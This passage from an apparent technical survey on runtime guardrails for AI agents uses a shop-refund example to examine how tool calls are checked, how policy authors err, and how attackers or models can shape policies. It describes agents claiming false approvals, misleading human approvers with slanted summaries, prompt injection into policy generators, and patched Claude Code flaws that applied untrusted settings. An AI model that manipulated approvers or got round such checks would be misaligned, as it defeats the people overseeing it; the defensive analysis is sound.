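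Rules on permissions may not catch this kind of behaviour. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and concluded that existing mechanisms check whether an action is permitted, when they need to check whether this use of it matches what the user intended. For example, if a customer asks only for a delivery date and the assistant refunds $150 to the correct card, the refund passes all three of the shop's rules. Rashidi's conclusion is a little too sweeping, because FORGE, which the survey includes, can encode some of the user's intent. One of its airline rules denies a booking that adds baggage the passenger didn't request. But someone has to anticipate each such case and write a rule for it.

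### What counts as output

The support assistant produces several kinds of output at once, and the guardrail has to treat each of them differently.

| Part of the output | Example from the shop | What the guardrail does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Your refund is on its way" | Checks it before the customer sees it |
| Tool name | The refund tool | Rejects it if the tool is unknown or forbidden |
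| Arguments | Order number, $240, card | Compares them with the order record |
| Stated reasons | "The parcel was clearly lost" | Gives them no weight as evidence |
| Claims of permission | "The manager approved this" | Looks for the approval in the shop's own records |

Tool names and arguments are untrusted, but a guardrail needs them because they specify the action the assistant is attempting. They can also hide what that action really does. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command by its real effect, so if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program. A well-formed argument may also be a guess. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's.

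A correct verdict never depends on the agent's stated reasons or claims of permission, so Anthropic can hide the agent's explanations from its classifier. This stops the agent from arguing its way to an approval.

### Output as a request for authority

Liu and colleagues state the general rule that model output is "an untrusted request for authority, never an authorization". *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to propose an action from the ability to issue the command that carries it out. A model that calls a payment service directly has both abilities, because its request is also the command. *Lingering Authority* (2026) keeps the abilities separate by letting an agent request an operation but not execute it until a separate component validates the request.

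The rule also covers the facts a verdict depends on. In *AID-Guard* (2026), the planning model can propose a tool call, but it cannot supply the authoritative identity of the requester, the label showing where data came from, the risk assessment or the report of what happened afterwards.

Suppose the assistant now requests a $240 refund to the original card and adds a note: "the manager approved this". The guardrail takes the order, amount and account from the call. Because the amount is over $200, the evaluator searches the approvals record, which the assistant cannot edit, for an unused approval of this exact refund. If it finds one, the verdict is allow. If it doesn't, the verdict is hold. The note makes no difference in either case:

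*E*(*P*, *a* with the note, *o*, *H*) = *E*(*P*, *a* without the note, *o*, *H*)

The shop can test this by submitting the same call with and without the note. If the verdict changes, the guardrail is treating the assistant's words as authoritative.

If an agent's note gives an approval number, the evaluator can use it to find the approval record but must take everything else from the record itself. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) assumes that an agent's references to approvals may be stale, reused or deliberately misleading, so its design rechecks the approval just before the action takes effect.

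The setting determines whose words can grant permission. Auto mode accepts the user's messages as authorisation, though it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. That makes sense when the user owns the project, but the shop's customers are strangers, so a ticket that mentions the manager's approval is no better evidence of it than the assistant's note. When one Claude Code agent hands work to another, its instruction arrives where a user's message would normally be, so the second agent's task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handoff, when it is still clear that an agent chose the task.

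Even if a guardrail ignores a model's claims to have permission, the model can still obtain real permission dishonestly. *APPA* (2026) proves that a model cannot forge an approval or widen an approver's powers, even if it controls everything in the prompt. But the proof does not cover bad decisions within the approver's powers, and the approver may be a person or another language model. If the supervisor approves refunds after reading only the assistant's summary of the ticket, the assistant can influence the decision with a misleading summary.

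### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A guardrail can check every output correctly and still allow harm if it judges each one alone, because one output can change the evidence that the evaluator uses to judge the next. Suppose the assistant may correct the payment details on an order. It replaces the card on the coat order with a stranger's card, which is a permitted edit, and then refunds $150 to "the account on the order". The refund passes all three rules because it needs no approval and matches the record the assistant has just changed.

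Liu and colleagues address this by evaluating the whole path of operations:

accept(*G*) ⇔ *φ*₁(*G*) ∧ *φ*₂(*G*) ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₙ(*G*)

Here *G* is the graph of planned operations and their connections, and each *φ* is a condition on the whole graph. One condition could forbid a refund to an account that the assistant changed earlier in the same path. Liu and colleagues also require checks while the agent runs, because retries and newly added steps change the graph.

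Judging outputs by their history can block a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, where agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with neither policy in place. The stricter policy prohibited any consequential action once untrusted content had entered the agent's context, and completion fell to 33.2%. The other checked whether the user had requested the effect and where its target came from, and completion was 62.5%. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, so the stricter one blocked much more useful work for little measurable gain in security. A support assistant reads strangers' tickets all day, so the stricter policy would block almost every refund.

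### Checked actions and unchecked prose

Many guardrails for agents check tool calls but let the final reply through unchecked. In *Agentao*'s main loop, a model response with no tool calls goes back to the user without a permission decision. Palumbo and colleagues found the same gap in their AgentDojo results. After they excluded attacks in which FORGE had blocked every harmful call, 0.2% of runs under the less strict policy still counted as successful attacks. Those attacks worked through the agent's final text, which FORGE did not check in that deployment.

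A guardrail that covers only tool calls can therefore check a sentence or miss it, depending on how the sentence leaves the system. If the assistant sends "we have refunded your $240" with an email tool, the text is an argument of the tool call and the guardrail can check it. If the assistant gives the same sentence as its final reply, the guardrail never examines it, and the customer may believe that the money is coming when no refund exists.

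The shop could also send every reply through an evaluator, but prose is harder to judge than a refund call. The call has a field for the amount, which ordinary code can compare with $200. A reply can promise the same refund in many ways without stating an amount, so the evaluator has to work out what the customer will understand. A search for card numbers enforces the shop's first rule reasonably well, but it cannot detect a false promise.

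## Trusting an honest policy author who can make mistakes

Even a guardrail that checked every tool call and every sentence of every reply would enforce only the policy somebody wrote for it. Designers who trust the policy author assume both that the policy's wording matches what the author intends and that the author intends the right thing.

Either claim can be false while the other is true, and an honest author can get both wrong. An author who leaves gaps in the policy on purpose is a separate threat.

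### Policy errors and enforcement errors

If the evaluator allows something harmful, at least one of three things has gone wrong.

| Mistake | What happened | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement error | The evaluator allowed what the policy forbids | It misread the amount and released a $240 refund without approval |
| Policy error in wording | The policy permits what its author meant to forbid | The author meant "any payout" but wrote "refund" |
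| Policy error in judgement | The author meant to permit something harmful | The author thought $2,000 was a safe limit |

All three can also run the other way and block legitimate work.

Suppose the shop introduces store credit. The policy author adds a permit that lets the assistant issue it, but leaves rule 2, which requires approval for refunds above $200, unchanged. A customer whose $240 coat never arrived then talks the assistant into offering $900 in store credit. The new permit covers the offer, rule 2 applies only to refunds, and no prohibition applies, so the evaluator returns allow, which is the correct verdict under the policy.

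Every part of the guardrail worked, but the policy contains a permit for this kind of call, so denial by default didn't block it. The shop has still given away $900 in credit, as it would have if the evaluator had crashed and failed open.

The remedy depends on what the author was thinking. If the author took "refund" to cover any payment to a customer, one edit fixes the rule. If the author believed that store credit costs the shop little and needs no limit, the wording matches what the author intended, and somebody has to persuade the author that a limit is needed.

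In some tests, the completeness of the rules has mattered more than the choice of evaluator. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave the same facts to a logic solver, a hand-written scoring program and a language model, and asked each to authorise or block tool calls. With a complete set of rules, all three judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Performance fell substantially when the rules on combinations of actions and on whether a tool's effects matched expectations were removed. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the three evaluators are equally good in general, but they do show that a sound evaluator can make wrong decisions when a rule is missing.

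*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's study of 118 failures by AI coding agents, includes a real omission of this kind. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then copied it into the change-log entry describing the removal. The developer had a scanner for secrets but had mistakenly left the change log out of what it checked.

### How honest authors go wrong

Some policies are too vague to enforce. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, report that in their experience at IBM Research, discussions easily produce policies too abstract to act on. Free-form wording then leads to ambiguous interpretations that nobody can reliably enforce or test. They propose a format in which policy authors list what a reply may and may not contain. At the shop, "be careful with customers' payment details" would become "no full card numbers". A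 precise list is easier to review for omissions, but it can still have them. For example, "refunds above $200" is precise but leaves out store credit.

Rules can also be sensible one at a time and harmful together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which each policy *j* gives a planned course of action a score *π*ⱼ between 0 and 1. The scores combine as

*v* = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *π*ⱼ)

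and a high enough *v* triggers an intervention. Suppose the shop intervenes above 0.4 and already has two policies that each give ordinary refunds a score of 0.2. The combined score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so refunds go through. A third policy with the same mild score raises it to 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, and the guardrail starts to interrupt every ordinary refund. The author of the third policy would not see this coming from reading that policy alone.

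### An assumption that runs through the literature

Designers rarely test for mistakes by the policy author. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism, from logical rules to permissions that expire, assumes a trustworthy author who has specified the policy correctly. The mechanisms address only whether the system then enforces that policy.

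Rashidi calls this the assumption of an honest policy author, but the neglected cases in the survey are all mistakes that an honest author could make. They are policies that are accidentally too permissive, that contradict themselves, or that grant too much because a narrower rule would have taken longer to write.

According to one study in the survey, between 69.0% and 98.6% of developers' published lists of forbidden commands were fragile, depending on the kind of weakness. Rashidi infers that authoring errors are plausibly at least as large a source of real-world risk as enforcement failures. The inference is reasonable, but these percentages don't measure how often policy errors cause harm. Lists of forbidden commands are also especially error-prone because they must name everything dangerous. The survey's "every" covers a modest number of designs, since its access control category holds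 six papers and Rashidi did not search exhaustively.

### Policies copied from the test answers

An evaluation can rest on the unstated assumption that the policy author made no mistakes. Researchers usually test a guardrail on tasks that they have labelled safe or unsafe. If they also derive the policy from those labels, an evaluator that applies the policy correctly will get a perfect score even when the labels are wrong. For example, if someone mislabels a $900 store credit as safe, the policy will permit it, the evaluator will allow it, and the test will count the result as correct.

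Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem and dealt with it openly in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. They built a chain of four agents, in which one reviews each task and another carries it out on a database of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. When an attacker controlled the reviewing agent, all 24 went through if there was no further check, and none went through if there was a policy check just before execution.

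In the main experiments, that policy copied the label on each task. Safin and colleagues say the 0% result therefore demonstrates enforcement, not an ability to identify unsafe actions. The result still shows that a compromised reviewer could not override the policy. In a further test, the attacker also held the key for signing approvals. The policy check alone stopped every attack, while signature checks alone stopped none, so the outcome depended entirely on the policy's content.

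They therefore repeated the attacks with a second policy, a hand-written list of the resources each type of action may touch. This policy did not use the labels, but it matched them on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe task went through.

The second policy avoids the direct copying, but it is still linked to the tests, though less closely, because the same group wrote the tasks, the labels and both policies. If everyone in the group overlooked something, these tests would not reveal it. The sample is also small. Even if the 24 unsafe tasks were a random sample of the unsafe requests the system will receive, a perfect score would be consistent with a policy that misses up to about 12% of such requests.

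*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates training and test scenarios more carefully for guards that learn from examples. It uses 698 scenarios to generate training data and keeps 254 others for human-reviewed tests. Every violation in the dataset uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard cannot score well just by learning which tools are forbidden. The tests measure how well a guard applies a given policy to new cases, but not whether the policy is right, because the policy defines the correct answer.

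To find errors in its policy, the shop needs test cases from someone who has not read the policy. A finance clerk who lists the ten worst things the assistant could do with the shop's money would probably include store credit.

### An owner's ceiling and an agent's limit

A design can limit the damage from some authors' mistakes instead of relying on one author to get everything right. OBPE, the proxy that Millstone and colleagues built, uses two tiers of policy. The party responsible for a data source writes the owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do there. A separate agent policy can narrow those permissions for one agent but never widen them. At the shop, the finance manager might write the owner policy for the payment service, and the support team might write the agent policy for its assistant.

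The two policies combine by what mathematicians call a meet, which here is the most permissive result that respects both. For verdicts, with deny < hold < allow, the meet is the lower of the two. For numerical limits it is the smaller number:

*L* = min(*L*_owner, *L*_agent)

Suppose the finance manager requires approval for refunds above $200 and the support team sets its own threshold at $50. The assistant can then refund up to min(200, 50) = $50 without approval. If the support team writes $500 instead, the limit is min(200, 500) = $200, so the finance manager's threshold still applies.

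| Refund | Owner policy ($200) | Result with agent limit of $50 | Result with agent limit of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $120 | Allow | Hold | Allow |
| $240 | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| $600 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Other restrictions combine similarly. If both policies list the fields an agent may see, the agent gets only the fields on both lists. If both filter the records, a record has to pass both filters. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, which removes a common source of mistakes.

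The owner's ceiling protects only against agent policies that are too loose. If the support team types $500 when it meant $50, the ceiling limits the mistake to $200. But if it types $5, the assistant has to ask for approval of almost every refund. A mistake by the finance manager is worse, because a ceiling of $2,000 would raise the limit for every agent that uses the payment service, except those with a stricter policy of their own. Forgetting to register an agent policy also loosens the limit, because a missing policy adds no restriction. An assistant that the support team meant to hold to $50 would then have the full $200.

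Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent policy cannot widen the owner's grant, on five conditions:

- The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call where the agent cannot alter it, every call and response passes through the proxy, and the proxy can see every field that the rules use.
- The policies and the trusted records stay fixed during the comparison, and the proxy denies any call that no owner rule permits.
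- Each restriction keeps its meaning when it reaches the business software. In particular, a record must really satisfy both filters, not just one.
- Any change to a request makes it more restrictive. If the proxy drops a field from an update, for example, the stored value must stay as it was.
- A held call sends nothing, and a later approval covers only the complete request that the approver saw.

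The condition on filters failed during the paper's own evaluation. In 116 trials, the simulated business software could not process the combined filters correctly, and in 65 of those it returned a broader selection than the policies called for. Excluding those trials barely changed the overall result, with OBPE reducing the rate of security failures by an estimated 41.2 percentage points with them and 40.5 without them. But the fault shows that software can give an agent more than the policies allow even when the proof about those policies is correct.

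The proof also doesn't cover the ordinary edit of adding a permit to a tier. Permits within a tier combine with "or", so a new one can widen what the tier allows. If the owner policy permits refunds of up to $200 and somebody adds a permit for refunds of any size on late parcels, the ceiling rises for late parcels, and the proof still holds, but for the higher ceiling.

The refund calculation above follows the formal model. The policies released with the prototype compare only text and true-or-false values, so none contains a dollar limit. The prototype's code can also lower a number in a request, but neither of the two systems shipped with it uses this feature. Lowering a refund would be a poor choice anyway, because a customer owed $120 would receive $50 without anyone having decided to underpay.

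### What policy analysis can catch

Software can find some policy errors before a guardrail goes into use. OBPE writes its basic rules in Cedar, a language for permissions, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit for verifying how Cedar policies behave. According to Millstone and colleagues, such analysis can find three kinds of fault. Each could occur at the shop:

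- **Conflicts.** One rule permits refunds for lost parcels, and another forbids refunds on orders with no delivery date. Lost parcels never have a delivery date, so the prohibition always wins.
- **Ineffective rules.** A permit for refunds under $50 adds nothing if another permit already covers refunds under $200.
- **Complete denials.** A prohibition is so broad that no refund can ever pass.

These are faults in how the rules relate to each other, so a program can find them without a description of what the shop wants. The store-credit policy has none of them. Its rules don't conflict, each has an effect, and ordinary refunds go through. An analyser would report no problem, because nothing in the text shows that the author meant rule 2 to cover credit too.

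The analysis also covers only part of what OBPE does. It checks whether a call is permitted or forbidden, but not which fields the proxy removes from the response, so it can treat two policies as identical even if they expose different data. It also needs an accurate formal description of the business software, which the released prototype doesn't include, and the prototype doesn't run the analysis. Millstone and colleagues leave it to a person to choose the right ceiling. They recommend that designated data stewards set it, that others review it, and that the people it affects be able to contest mistakes.

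### Checking prohibitions against permissions

Another check targets rules that forbid too much. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies systems in which a machine-learning model decides who may access what. A small trusted program sits in front of the model and refuses every request on a hard-deny list, which people usually write from a description of the policy. Verifying the program shows that it refuses everything on the list, but not that the list is right.

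They call a hard-deny set *H* sound if it contains nothing that the policy grants:

*H* is sound ⇔ there is no request *x* such that *x* ∈ *H* and the policy grants *x*

They took five public policies, turned sentences from the plain-language descriptions into prohibitions, and tested each prohibition against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. One of them wrote 23 prohibitions from explicit restrictions, such as sentences with "only" or "except", and 16 were unsound. Three language models that had not seen the formal rules did little better, and between 50% and 66% of their prohibitions were unsound.

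The unsound prohibitions usually came from a sentence taken out of context. One description restricts sending, viewing and searching invoices to the sales department, but another rule lets auditors read invoices. Forbidding everyone outside sales from reading invoices therefore locks out the auditors. Across the unsound prohibitions that they could trace, another rule granted about 97% of the wrongly forbidden requests. At the shop, "only supervisors can issue refunds" might appear in the staff handbook's section on damaged goods and be true only there.

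Such mistakes are easy to overlook because they look like caution. Without the check, the lists would have denied between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. In a simulated system based on one policy, the unchecked list let through slightly fewer forbidden requests than the checked list (15.8% compared with 16.4%), but it also blocked 58% of legitimate ones. It would still have scored better in an evaluation that counted only forbidden requests.

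Spot checks are a weak substitute for testing every request. If a prohibition wrongly covers 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 51% chance of containing none of them. A prohibition can also pass because it covers no requests, as 12 of the language models' 113 prohibitions did. One applied only to registered private recipients, but every private recipient in the system was unregistered. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also require each prohibition to cover at least one request.

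The error rates can't be used to predict those at other organisations, because only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions and the three language models came from one company. The audit still supplies some of the evidence on authoring mistakes that Rashidi found missing. For each of 15 sentences, everyone who tried to formalise it produced an unsound prohibition.

The soundness check assumes that the policy's grants are correct, so a mistaken grant can make it reject a prohibition the shop needs. Suppose the finance manager tells the shop's engineers that no payout above $200 may go out without approval, and they add this to the hard-deny list. The check rejects the prohibition because it covers the $900 store credit that the policy permits. Under Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's procedure, an analyst narrows or discards a prohibition that fails. If the analyst narrowed this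 one to cash refunds, it would pass the check, but large store credits could still go out without approval. The check has found a real contradiction, but only someone who knows what the shop wants can tell that the mistake is in the grant.

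## Policies written by attackers, third parties or models

The shop gave away $900 in store credit because the policy's author overlooked a case. A dishonest author could write the same permit rule on purpose, and the evaluator would return the same verdict.

Designers exclude malicious policy authors from their threat models because even a sound evaluator guarantees only that the outputs it lets through comply with the policy. An attacker who writes the policy can make it permit everything, in which case the guarantee still holds but no longer protects the system. The evaluator can't detect this, because the policy is its only standard for judging an output.

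Calling policy authors untrusted doesn't remove the need to trust them for safety. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, excludes policy authors from its trusted computing base and assumes they may be adversarial, but it doesn't aim to protect against people who deliberately deploy unsafe policies. These positions are consistent because the design aims only to apply whatever policy it receives in a repeatable way. A shop that wants to keep its money safe still has to trust the policy author. *AC4A* (2026), an access control framework for agents, explicitly lists the permissions it receives as trusted.

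### What a malicious author can do

A malicious author may have up to five powers.

| Power | Example at the shop | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit forbidden outputs | A rule allows refunds of any size to one card | A ceiling that someone else sets; review |
| Block legitimate outputs | A rule denies all refunds in December | Review |
| Read data the evaluator sees | A rule sends each order record to an outside address | A language with no network functions |
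| Run code inside the evaluator | A rule starts a program that edits the approvals record | A language that can only compute a verdict |
| Consume the evaluator's resources | A rule compares every order with every other order | Limits on the cost of a rule |

No useful policy language could remove the powers to permit and to block, because they are inherent in writing rules. The other three powers depend on the language and the software that runs it, so designers can remove or restrict them.

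This difference matters most when several parties share an evaluator. Suppose the shop rents its guardrail from a company that serves 300 shops, each of which writes its own rules. A shop that permits reckless refunds loses its own money. But if its rules can run code inside the evaluator, they may reach the order records of the other 299 shops, and a rule that takes a lot of computation may delay everyone's verdicts. The company can let each shop write bad rules for itself, but it cannot safely give any shop the last three powers.

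An owner's ceiling, like the one Millstone and colleagues use, limits what a policy author beneath it can permit. This holds even if the author is malicious, because their proof doesn't depend on the motives of anyone beneath the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't limit what a malicious author can block.

Authors who share one set of rules can also interfere with each other. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no prohibition does. One malicious prohibition can therefore override every permit others wrote. A malicious permit takes effect unless a prohibition covers the same request.

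A permit that lets the assistant edit the policy may be the most dangerous kind. Its author wouldn't need to decide in advance which harm to allow, because anyone who later gained control of the assistant could write further permits. Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies of this kind from FORGE's guarantee.

### How outsiders become policy authors

A guardrail's policy often has authors besides the person who officially writes it. The guardrail may also take rules from project files, packages, other tenants or settings that a user wrote for a different purpose.

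Coding agents can read settings from the folder they work in, so a folder downloaded from a stranger may contain the stranger's settings. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they open it. Until the user says yes, nothing in the folder should have any authority.

Two flaws in Claude Code, both now patched, let a project's content take effect before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's (NVD) *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted folder before the user accepted the trust dialog. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* (January 2026) reports that versions before 2.0.65 could apply a malicious repository's settings before the user confirmed trust, which could expose the user's API keys, the secret codes that give access to a paid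 service. GitHub rated this flaw 5.3.

Rashidi places both flaws in the interval between when a user opens an untrusted repository and when their decision takes effect. During that interval the program failed open, treating an unanswered question as a yes. The patches make the program wait for the user's decision, but the user can still make the wrong one.

Shared rule packs raise the same problem more slowly. The shop might import a pack of card-number patterns that another company maintains instead of writing its own. That company becomes a policy author, and each of its updates is a new policy. An update that adds an exception for one card could take effect months after anyone at the shop last read the rules.

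In Zhang's Agent libOS, an agent package can declare the permissions it needs, but the declaration normally only informs the operator's review and grants nothing. The one exception is that an accepted package gets access to a fresh private copy of its files. A similar approach might work for rule packs. The shop could treat a permit in an imported pack as a request that has no effect until the finance manager adopts it.

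Users can also weaken a guardrail with rules they wrote themselves. Claude Code lets users mark some commands as always allowed, and many allowed whole classes of commands for convenience while they were still approving other actions by hand. In auto mode, these rules would let the agent run the most dangerous commands without the classifier checking them. Anthropic therefore made auto mode drop rules known to allow arbitrary code execution, such as blanket access to the command line or to script interpreters. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

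Anthropic describes this as a best-effort measure and says that any such list will be incomplete. Users can also write policy in other ways, by editing what the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. To keep the agent from writing policy too, the default rules block it from changing its own permission settings.

### When a model writes the policy

Writing policies by hand is slow, especially when an agent has many tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) sorts agent defences by the source of their policies, and in many of them a language model writes the policy for each task. Some of these models receive only the task or other trusted data, while at least one receives the agent's full context. If that context includes text from a third party, the third party can influence the policy.

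*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an "authorship hazard" in dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under agreements that software enforces. The data provider's agent reads the company's records and drafts the policy for sharing them. An attacker can plant instructions in a column name or sample value. The attacker may be a customer whose own agents the policy will restrict.

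In this design, an agent may draft a policy, but only a person's approval can put it into force, and no agent can reach the approval service. An attacker could still influence the policy by shaping a draft that the person then approves.

Developers can narrow the indirect route by controlling what the model reads. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model writes a policy from the user's request and any context the developer has marked as trusted. For a request to organise files, the policy might allow deletions only in the temporary folder. The model also gives a reason for each rule, which people can audit later. Trusting more context can make the policy more accurate, but it also gives attackers more places to interfere.

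*Progent* (2025) also starts from trusted material. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, assuming the user is benign. Later updates may draw on text the agent finds while working, and *Progent* warns that these need careful design to avoid new openings for attack. At the shop, even the first policy would be at risk, because the "user" is a customer.

### Attack records as input

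Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, deliberately give their policy generator untrusted text. It reads three kinds of input before the guardrail goes into use:

- Tool specifications, which the threat model assumes an attacker cannot change.
- Trusted tasks, with the steps that complete them.
- Records of attacks, including the text of the malicious instructions and what the agent did in response.

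The attack records help the generator to find missing rules, but they also put an attacker's words in front of the model that writes the policy. ActGov's prompt therefore tells the generator that attack evidence may only restrict what agents can do, and may never grant a new permission. If *G* is the generator, *T* the trusted input and *U* the untrusted input, the aim is

allowed(*G*(*T*, *U*)) ⊆ allowed(*G*(*T*, ∅))

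Reading untrusted text should never make the policy allow something that it would otherwise have denied. This is a sensible aim, but including it in the prompt doesn't enforce it. A model that reads a malicious instruction may follow it, which is why the shop put a guardrail around its assistant.

ActGov also checks the drafted policy with a solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a logical formula. The solver looks for any case in which the policy would break a security requirement that someone wrote beforehand. If it finds one, the generator has to revise the policy. Administrators then review the policy before it takes effect, and it stays fixed while the agent works.

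The solver tests only the requirements on its list, so a clean result does not rule out exploitable loopholes, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. For example, if planted text leads the generator to write a rule permitting unlimited store credit, and no requirement mentions store credit, only the administrator can catch the rule.

A solver could also enforce the aim directly. The shop could generate one policy from trusted input alone and a second from the same input plus the attack records, then have the solver search for any action that only the second allows. Cedar's tools can already compare two sets of Cedar policies in this way.

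Zhang and colleagues tested policies that people had reviewed on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, and attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases. On AgentDyn with one of the models, the agent completed 60.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without a guardrail. They then removed the human review and had three different models write policies from less data in fewer rounds. Attacks still succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, but the agent completed only 28.3% to 53.3% of ordinary tasks. The drop can't be attributed to the missing review alone, since the amount of data and the number of rounds also changed.

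Policies also transferred badly to new tasks. A policy built for AgentDojo blocked every attack in AgentDyn but let the agent complete only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding new tools without updating a generated policy might cause similar over-blocking.

These results do not measure how well ActGov resists attacks on its generator, because the benchmarks' planted instructions aim to mislead the agent doing the task, not the model writing the policy. Even if the generator never granted a permission because of untrusted text, an attacker could still try to make it block legitimate work. For instance, an attacker could send fake attacks that closely resemble ordinary complaints about late parcels, hoping the generator will forbid refunds for late parcels.

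The assumption about tool specifications may also fail. It is reasonable if the shop writes its own tools, but suppliers write the descriptions of third-party tools. *Agentao* treats such descriptions as untrusted. If a supplier described a payment tool as "read-only" and ActGov's generator read that description, the supplier would have influenced the policy.

Some systems infer rules from behaviour, so an attacker may not need to address a language model to influence them. *AgentGuardian* (2026) analyses records of an agent's actions, groups similar inputs to each tool and turns the patterns into access rules. If an attacker took part in the recorded work, or the agent overstepped during it, the resulting rules could treat that behaviour as normal.

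### Languages that limit the author

A restricted policy language can remove most of the powers an author doesn't need. According to AWS News' *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* (2023), Cedar has no loops or stateful operations, so the time for each decision is predictable. A Cedar rule works from the request and the data the application supplies, and its only result is whether it applies. It can't send that data to an outside address or start a program.

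Cedar leaves out many common functions for formatting text and changing lists. *Security requirement*, part of Cedar's official documentation, gives two reasons: these functions make automated reasoning about policies harder, and policy authors may work outside the team that runs the service or even be external customers.

The restriction shifts work to the application. If an account number has spaces in one record and none in another, the shop's software has to convert both to the same format before it calls Cedar. The conversion code becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a mistake there could make two different accounts look the same.

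Restricting a policy language doesn't stop an author from writing misleading rules. Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, so a malicious author could write a prohibition that looks protective but always produces an error. *Cedar* (2024) describes a validator that uses declared data types to catch some mistakes before a policy goes into use. According to Cedar's security documentation, however, the language's developers are responsible for evaluating policies correctly, and users are responsible for writing the right ones.

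Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source policy engine, has a built-in function that can send a web request while a rule runs. Policies can use it to fetch current data, but a malicious author could also use it to send order records elsewhere. Operators can list the functions that policies may use, and OPA's checking tool rejects any policy that needs a function not on the list. The list protects the shop only if someone other than the policy's author controls it and runs the check.

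Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also limits computation. It accepts some validation rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. When someone adds such a rule to a custom resource type, Kubernetes estimates the most computation it could need and rejects the rule if the estimate is too high. At run time, it also stops any evaluation that exceeds a set limit on computation.

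Such a limit would stop the rule that compares every order with every other, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 orders. The guardrail then has to deny the refund, because if it skipped the unfinished rule, an author could disable a prohibition by making it exceed the limit. Each tenant also needs a separate limit, or one tenant's rules could use up the computation available to all tenants and block legitimate refunds.

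None of these restrictions fully prevents a policy author from learning what the evaluator sees. A tenant who can write a rule about a hidden field and see the verdict learns one yes-or-no fact about that field from each verdict.

### Signing and separate review

A digital signature lets the evaluator confirm who approved a policy and that nobody has changed it since. If the shop's evaluator accepts only policies signed with the finance manager's key, an attacker who can edit the stored file can no longer change the rules. Liu and colleagues require signed artifacts for a similar reason. They also fix the policy version before the agent fetches outside content, so fetched text cannot switch the policy to another version.

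A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a policy's rules are good, so the evaluator will accept a harmful policy if the finance manager is dishonest or signs without reading it. An old policy's signature also stays valid, so the evaluator needs a version number or an expiry date to stop an attacker from restoring last year's $2,000 limit. Lee and Lee make each approval expire quickly, apply only to the exact draft and work only once.

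Separate review can limit the two powers that languages and signatures do not. The reviewer has to see everything that affects the policy's meaning, including the labels it uses. Suppose the shop rewrites rule 1 to forbid any field labelled "card data" in a reply. If a model later changes the label on stored card numbers to "order reference", the rule's text stays the same, but it no longer stops the assistant from sending card numbers to customers.

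Lee and Lee measured how easily a review of the text alone misses such changes. They made 90 separate edits to a sample agreement and tested each against 344,512 possible requests. Six edits changed only a field's sensitivity label. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but a program that looked for risky changes in the policy text missed them.

The program also had trouble with edits to the text itself. Of the 84 edits, 69 changed what the agreement allowed or required. Under a narrow reading of its criteria, the program missed 33 of these. Under a broader reading it missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. Lee and Lee built the edits to test the design, so these numbers don't measure how often such changes occur in practice. The test also measured only whether an edit would reach a reviewer, not whether the reviewer would notice the problem.

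Their remedy is to treat a label change as a policy change and send it to two approvers, but they have not yet built the central label registry this requires. *AgentCap* similarly treats data-origin labels as security-critical configuration that deployers must supply.

A model can produce drafts faster than people can review them. In Lee and Lee's simulations, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, if each approver could handle 20 reviews per period. Lee and Lee propose capping how many flagged drafts one person may approve, with the rest waiting in a visible queue, so that a busy reviewer cannot approve everything. The cap also delays some corrections, because a change that makes a label stricter needs the same extra review as one that loosens it. If somebody has labelled card numbers as harmless by mistake, the numbers stay exposed until the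 reviewers reach the fix.

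## Evaluators made of rules and code

Once the shop has an approved policy, its guardrail needs an evaluator to apply the rules to each output. A rule evaluator is ordinary code that always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, so developers can test small evaluators very thoroughly and prove facts about larger ones.

### A $250 refund, step by step

Suppose a customer's $250 boots arrive damaged. The assistant proposes refunding the card used to buy them, and nobody has approved the refund yet.

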